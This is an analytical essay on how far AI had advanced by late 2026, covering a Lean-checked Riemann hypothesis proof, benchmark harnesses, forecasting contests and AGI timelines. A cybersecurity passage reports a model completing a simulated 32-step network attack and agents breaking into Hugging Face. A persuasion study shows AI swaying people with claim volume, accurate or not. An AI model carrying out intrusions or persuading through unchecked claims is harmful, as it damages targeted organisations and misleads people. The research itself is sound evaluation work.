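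In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a polynomial formula moves points around without flattening space anywhere, another polynomial formula can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof. Refuting such a claim takes only one counterexample, rather than an argument that covers every case, as a proof would.

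### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium problems. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force pushes on the fluid. The agents took less than four days, according to HotNews.ro's *Dispută în lumea matematicii*. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted results that he and Alpöge had obtained on related equations. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their work to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster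 saw similarities between OpenAI's project and his own, and a public dispute followed.

OpenAI wrote its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof had also passed checkers built by members of the Lean community. The logic therefore seems sound, but mathematicians still dispute whether the proof answers the original question. The Clay Institute's official statement allows a smooth outside force in a proof of breakdown, subject to some conditions. A proof without any outside force would be a stronger result, because it would show that the breakdown can arise from the fluid alone. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI.

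In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop". HotNews.ro counts 377 problems and Understanding AI 706 significant results, while Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counts 719 manuscripts and The Next Web 722. The counts probably differ partly because one problem can lead to several results or manuscripts, but that can't explain the gap between 719 and 722, both of which count manuscripts. The Next Web reported that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI said the others could contain errors. The totals therefore include claims that still need to be verified.

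### What the Riemann hypothesis says

A prime number, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7, is a whole number above 1 that divides evenly only by 1 and itself. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in every ln *t* is prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*:

Li(*x*) = ∫₂ˣ d*t* / ln *t*

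For *x* = 1,000,000, the estimate is 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 129. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error always stays small. Lowell Schoenfeld worked out in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* above a few thousand

error < √*x* × ln *x* / (8π).

For primes up to one million, this limit is about 550. Primes look randomly spaced over short ranges, but if the hypothesis is true, their count always stays close to the estimate.

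Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. The function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s*. It equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part ½. A single exception would make the count of primes sometimes differ from its estimate by more than Schoenfeld's formula allows. Computers had checked trillions of zeros, but a proof has to cover all of them.

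In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. That was reasonable, because there are infinitely many zeros, and even a proof covering 100% of them could leave exceptions.

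### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length from his four-page statement about the work. His timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant". According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods. A day later they had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

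The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial that equals zero at every point he wants to count. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, so there can be at most *d* points. If the polynomial has a zero of multiplicity *m* at each point, meaning that the zero counts *m* times, the limit improves to

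number of points ≤ *d*/*m*.

For example, a polynomial of degree 12 whose zeros each have multiplicity 3 can have at most four distinct zeros instead of 12. Stepanov used derivatives to get this multiplicity, which is difficult to do with whole numbers because they can't be differentiated.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of "theta lifts", which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He had seen how two ideas fitted together in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude to a setting where they might work for primes.

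Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, it suggested a length of √*X*, so primes up to a million would need a chain of 1,000 lifts. Alpöge calls this one of tens of contributions that left him in awe, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists among the gaps in his knowledge higher-rank automorphic forms, which are more complicated functions of the same symmetric kind.

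### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. A Lean file contains a theorem and instructions for proving it. Lean turns the instructions into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts the theorem only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems. Someone proving that two even numbers add up to an even number has to write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and justify even the obvious step from 2*a* + 2*b* to 2(*a* + *b*).

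The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to Understanding AI, this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Mehta reports that AI agents from the start-up Axiom Math used about 16 million lines to translate the whole Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work. Alpöge said an ordinary written version of the 17-million-line code would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the figure may not be reliable.

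Code that passes Lean's checks could still fail to prove the hypothesis. The formal theorem might differ from what its name suggests, the files might rely on an unproved assumption, or Lean's kernel might have a bug. Mathematicians checked for all three problems within a day.

To rule out a misstated theorem, they compared it with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean. Two independent tools and Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the statements matched. Sutherland also used the proof to test other statements equivalent to the hypothesis.

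Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo searched the proof's files for hidden assumptions. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet *L*-functions, the best-known relatives of the zeta function.

A kernel bug is unlikely to explain the result, because several kernels accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written kernels in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Rubinstein put all the files through Lean's own kernel and used an independent one, nanoda, to check the 1,484,729 declarations behind the five theorems. Sutherland's run of nanoda took about 28 minutes, and another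 checker, con-leche, took just over three. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The community's checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

On 21 November, the nonprofit that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's software helped check a proof by Anthropic's software. This matters less than it might seem, because the kernels determined the result and anyone can rerun his scripts.

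Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter than the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000. By 26 November the compact edition had compiled in full and passed checks by six kernels in Rubinstein's tests, and Sutherland's separate runs gave the same result.

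A claim to have "debunked" the original proof also spread widely, and *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) criticises the people who amplified it. Refuting the proof would require showing that the theorem is misstated, the axioms are inconsistent, or all these checkers share a bug.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 4 December 2026). The rules require that at least two years pass after a solution appears in a qualifying publication and that mathematicians generally accept it.

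### Masullo's rival proof

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published another claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had worked on it for almost 12 years and had not used AI. His former doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, had been checking the manuscript of more than 900 pages for months. The two had planned to spend another year improving it.

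Conrad called the proof credible and without major gaps, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Masullo said the paper was in no way fit for submission. Within eight hours, several mathematicians had told Vakil about errors that AI models had helped them find, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026). Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve these errors first, and declined to vouch even for the overall strategy. They were still unresolved when TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* appeared in late November.

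Masullo's proof is therefore an unverified draft, though it may still be right. Readers found errors in it quickly, which is further evidence that AI is useful in mathematics, but the draft also had many more readers once it was public.

### What forecasters expected

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said 35 days before the announcement that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI", and suggested 2050 as a possible date. The forecast on the website Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July, and was 2035 a week before the announcement. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05%.

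Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the superforecasters may have been reasonable but unlucky. Claude's forecast of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, is much harder to defend. A few people did expect a proof this soon. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that there would be one by the end of 2026, and Schwartz won $200.

People may now be overcorrecting. After the announcement, the chance on a prediction market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. This Millennium problem is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. thezvi rightly considers the jump in the odds an overreaction, because solving one hard problem gives little evidence of how hard a very different one is.

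### Whether Claude outthought the mathematicians

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's Move 37. He expects people to look back on it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental work there is. The strongest evidence for this view is how little progress anyone else was making. In May 2026, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that nothing was happening and that he didn't expect anything to happen. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, had no good idea how to start. Alpöge and Claude had a proof six months later, so together they outthought everyone who had tried.

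It is less clear that Claude would have done so without Alpöge. The closest thing to a control is Anthropic's attempt in August, when Claude failed to prove the hypothesis. Claude succeeded in November, after Alpöge had supplied an approach. But the comparison is rough, because Claude may have improved between the two attempts, and in August OpenAI had not yet announced the result that begins Alpöge's timeline.

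Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He described the collaboration as "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton, and he said after graduating from Harvard that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see the collaboration as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone.

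Strogatz's comparison fits the start of the project better than the end. Alpöge set the aim and direction, but Claude chose many of the later steps, and Lean verified them. Unlike a jockey, who can see where the horse is going, Alpöge could not fully follow parts of the proof even after it was finished. The evidence for who did what is mostly his own statement, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic had gone public the day before, though he rejects a cynical reading of the timing. He may be giving Claude too much credit, but mathematicians rarely give away credit for the most famous problem in their field.

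### A proof that nobody fully understands

Maynard said he was "super excited" that the problem was solved, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and that no human yet fully understood it. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. He had spent months on Masullo's manuscript, which may have strengthened his opinion, but the complaint is serious.

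Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis was true and wanted more from a proof than confirmation. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile hoped for a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. But he said the proof would have to be both correct and understood.

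A correct proof is very useful even before people understand it. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those results now hold without that condition. People may come to understand the proof later, as they did with an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts had worked out how that proof works by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *Riemann hypothesis* page, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

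Premise 3 is about whether AI can exceed human ability, not whether people can understand the result. A correct proof that its human co-author can't fully follow is, if anything, evidence for the premise in mathematics. But explaining proofs is also part of mathematics, and AI has so far done this less well. Rubinstein has used the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof for people. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long, and its argument for the Riemann hypothesis still depended on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

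## What AI can and cannot do in other fields

Two days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang of Meta argued that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from greatly surpassing people in every field. He said the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). By plumbing he presumably means connecting a model to the data, software and equipment that a job requires.

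In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Wang thinks those problems demand more intellect than most engineers and business people need at work, yet o3 could not do those people's jobs. He concludes that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Over the next two years, developers supplied more of the missing knowledge and tools, and models became good at coding and cybersecurity. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most demanding problem people have ever posed, so he expects the same to happen in every other field.

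*Understanding AI* suggests that the ability that solved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and code. Models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

Wang treats intellectual difficulty as a single scale, on which anyone who can reach the top can also manage everything below. That is roughly true of people but may not be true of machines. His claim is hard to refute, because he could blame any failure on missing know-how. But it does make one testable prediction, that a model which does badly at a task should do much better with the right information and tools, without becoming any more intelligent.

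### Learning an unfamiliar game

The best test of that prediction is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that continues Chollet's ARC series. Players receive no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people solved all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with the median for the people who completed that level.

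In September 2026 the foundation behind the test ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and condenses the history when it gets long. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

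OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from what remained of the record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

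ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Deciding what to write down is, after all, part of thinking. But human players don't lose their reasoning between moves, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people.

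Astra's improvement is good evidence for Wang's point about plumbing, because the same model went from failing much of the test to solving nearly all of it when only the software around it changed. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, Astra did better on these games than a typical person, although the action count excludes any practice during training.

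The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a wedding planner's goals can shift when relatives change their minds. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Persuasion

We now have unusually good evidence on persuasion, a task that involves other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

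| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect, and none of these estimates was higher than AI's average effect.

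Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion grew by only one point, which could easily be chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion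 very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

The AI won because it could find and type about eight times as many claims per conversation as even the coached debaters, who made fewer than five. The humans could neither paste in prepared text nor type while they waited for a reply. Line for line, the AI did not argue better than a coached champion, which makes the result less impressive as evidence of intelligence. In a real contest the reason may not matter much, since a campaign that uses AI would still win the argument.

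The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21 pence on average, and the canvassers by about 7.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. The experiments also involved strangers who were paid to take part, and they tested only text. A salesman talking to someone in person, or an old friend, might do better than any of these persuaders.

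### Forecasting

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that people are already close to the limit in both areas, because most of the remaining error is chance. The persuasion experiments don't refute the prediction, since the most anyone gave up was £1, and forecasting results are more direct evidence.

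The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, against a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_Pros),

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If a bill passes after the Pros gave it a 75% chance and the bots 60%, the bots score 100 × ln 0.8, or about −22. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

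| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' summer lead over the bots, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), is far too small to distinguish from luck. The same was true in spring, when the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions. Metaculus warned against calling the spring result a tie, because a sample of this size could fail to reveal a modest lead for either side. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. The best individual people are still slightly ahead of the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

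Bots have done even better in an open forecasting competition. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times. During the competition, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. The human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the questions look only about four months ahead.

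The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate comparison and announced its July results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of human superforecasters and so has an obvious interest in the answer, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It adds that AI forecasters overreact to the news because they follow the markets. It also cites the Pros' large lead over the bots at Metaculus, but the Pros had no such lead in either 2026 tournament.

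Some fairly independent forecasters have changed their minds too. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the models are now close.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows AI to match the best human forecasters but not to surpass them. If the bots stop improving at about the level of the best people, the two will look right that there was little left to predict except chance. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next year or two, there was more room to improve on human forecasts than they thought. AI forecasts are already much cheaper and faster. Astral Codex Ten bought an AI forecast about the common cold that took five minutes and cost $8, while a forecast from human superforecasters can cost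 more than $10,000 and take a week.

Forecasting bots seem weaker on conditional questions, such as how much more or less likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago and found that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there still think AI is worse than the top superforecasters. This weakness matters to whether AI could outthink people, because choosing a plan means forecasting what would happen under each alternative.

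### Computers, networks and laboratories

A forecaster only has to produce a number, but most office work requires many correct actions in a row. *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as spreadsheets and email. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model at the time completed 12%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. OpenAI has since released Astra, which it described in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, as the world's best computer-use model.

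Results for longer tasks depend heavily on whether unfinished work earns credit. Suppose an agent fills in an expense claim correctly but doesn't submit it, so the employee isn't reimbursed. Partial scoring might give the agent 90%, while all-or-nothing scoring would give it zero. If an agent performs each step correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get an average of 49 steps right in a 50-step task but complete the whole task only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). A high partial score therefore suggests that an agent can do the individual steps, but not that it can reliably finish the task without supervision.

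Cybersecurity tests show the same difference. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, and it estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulation was easier to attack than a real company in one important way, because no defenders were watching the network. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked a real company.

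Laboratory biology has produced the least impressive result. In February 2026, the research organisation Active Site published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the first group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% in the second. The first group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

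The trial used models from the middle of 2025, which are already old by the standards of this field. It also tested whether AI helps beginners, rather than how well AI understands biology, and a beginner may lack the manual skill to carry out a procedure that a model has explained perfectly. Even so, the trial is a useful warning about Wang's third item, experimentation. Advice that looks excellent on a written test may make little difference in the lab, and researchers can only discover this by running slow and expensive trials.

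### Paid work and driving

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

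Today's agents are much more capable, so that figure is a poor guide to what they can do now, but it shows how uneven abilities can be at a single moment. Three months earlier, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few freelance animators could do. Wang could reply that the agents lacked know-how and plumbing, and some did fail for mundane reasons, such as producing files that would not open. But know-how may be most of what a client pays an animator for. The phrase "remaining gap" makes it sound small, when in some jobs it may be nearly all of the work.

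Driving is a good example of a physical task, and LeCun used it against Musk. In a study by the robotaxi company Waymo of its own cars, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with the records of human drivers in the same cities. The robotaxis had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. They operate only in areas that Waymo has prepared for, but within those areas they already seem to drive more safely than people do. This doesn't answer LeCun's complaint, which was about learning. Waymo's system needed millions of miles of practice and many years of engineering, while a teenager needs 20 hours.

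### How a score can mislead

Some of these results may be wrong because the benchmarks are flawed. In SWE-bench Verified, memorised solutions raised scores and faulty tests lowered them. Forecasting results can also be wrong, because researchers often save time by asking a bot about events that have already happened, and the bot may find an article that reveals the outcome.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that bots match human forecasters, casts doubt on several of these claims for this reason. It also describes a subtler fault in a test on 177 past questions. The test used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The AI scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, but the researchers had applied a statistical correction to the AI's probabilities and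 not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the AI scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also mislead readers. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter, and that The Next Web's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement in a few months. A low score can also understate a model's ability. Anyone who relied on Sol's 7.8% in July would have thought it was hopeless at puzzle games, when much of the trouble was that it kept losing its memory.

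The most common problem is that researchers choose tasks that are easy to score. Suppose that 40% of a job consists of tasks that a program can check, and that an AI succeeds at 95% of these but only 30% of the rest. The AI would score 95% on a benchmark made up only of checkable tasks, but would succeed at 56% of the whole job (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 30). Developers add to the problem by training AI on the same kind of task, because reinforcement learning works best when results can be checked. Benchmarks then measure the abilities that training favours and show little about the others. The gap that Naam found between METR's time horizons and the companies' own records is about what we would expect from this.

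Persuasion and forecasting are partial exceptions. No program can tell whether an argument will convince somebody or whether a government will fall, but both can eventually be scored by how the listener responds or what happens. AI performs at or above expert level in both, which counts against the idea that it is good only at mathematics and code. However, both tasks are short and involve only text. AI does worst at work that takes many steps, has no agreed standard of success or requires handling physical objects.

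The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, reached a similar conclusion early in the year. According to Outlook India's summary, general-purpose systems can write code and solve advanced problems in mathematics and science, but they still make basic errors in projects with many steps and produce false information. The report predates most of the models discussed here. These newer models are much better at what they do best than the systems it described, but there is less evidence about how much they have improved in their weakest areas.

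### When experts expect AI to match people everywhere

Forecasts of when AI will catch up in every field differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

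People often quote the year 2050 without mentioning that it assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree AGI had arrived by then. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The definition is also strict. An AI that outperformed nearly every lawyer, doctor and programmer would not qualify if it were only mediocre at planning weddings.

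The research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical tasks, so it should take longer than outthinking humans. Yet researchers gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the date has since moved to 2042. The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and their date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording.

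Both groups' records give some reason to expect earlier dates than they forecast. AI Impacts' respondents moved their estimate 13 years closer in a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, and its panel answered in April and May, before Astra's results or the Riemann proof. But experts have mostly underestimated progress on tests, which tend to cover the tasks at which AI improves fastest, so they could still be right about when the last occupation will be automated.

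The AI Futures Project expects all this much sooner. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) has AI overtaking people in every field by the end of 2027. The scenario was not quite a forecast, because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2028 more likely when it was published. By the end of 2025 he had moved his estimate to around 2030. The group relies heavily on extrapolating METR's time horizons, so its dates depend on whether skill at well-specified software tasks carries over to other work. Wang and Understanding AI disagree about whether it does.

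## Whether human groups and people using AI would keep pace

Most of these forecasts compare AI with one worker at a time, but humans can usually compete better in groups or with tools than as unaided individuals. No physicist could have found the Higgs boson alone, and ATLAS, one of the two collaborations that found it, has thousands of members. Someone who accepts that AI will outthink every individual can therefore still deny premise 4, by arguing either that groups and institutions already outthink any individual or that people who use AI will become more capable as it improves.

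### How well groups think

In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Woolley and colleagues (2010) looked for a group counterpart of *g*. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five, on tasks that included puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the work. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, and they called the factor behind this *c*. It was not strongly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members or with the intelligence of its cleverest member. It predicted how well groups did on a separate architectural design task (a coefficient of 0.36) much better than average intelligence did (0.05).

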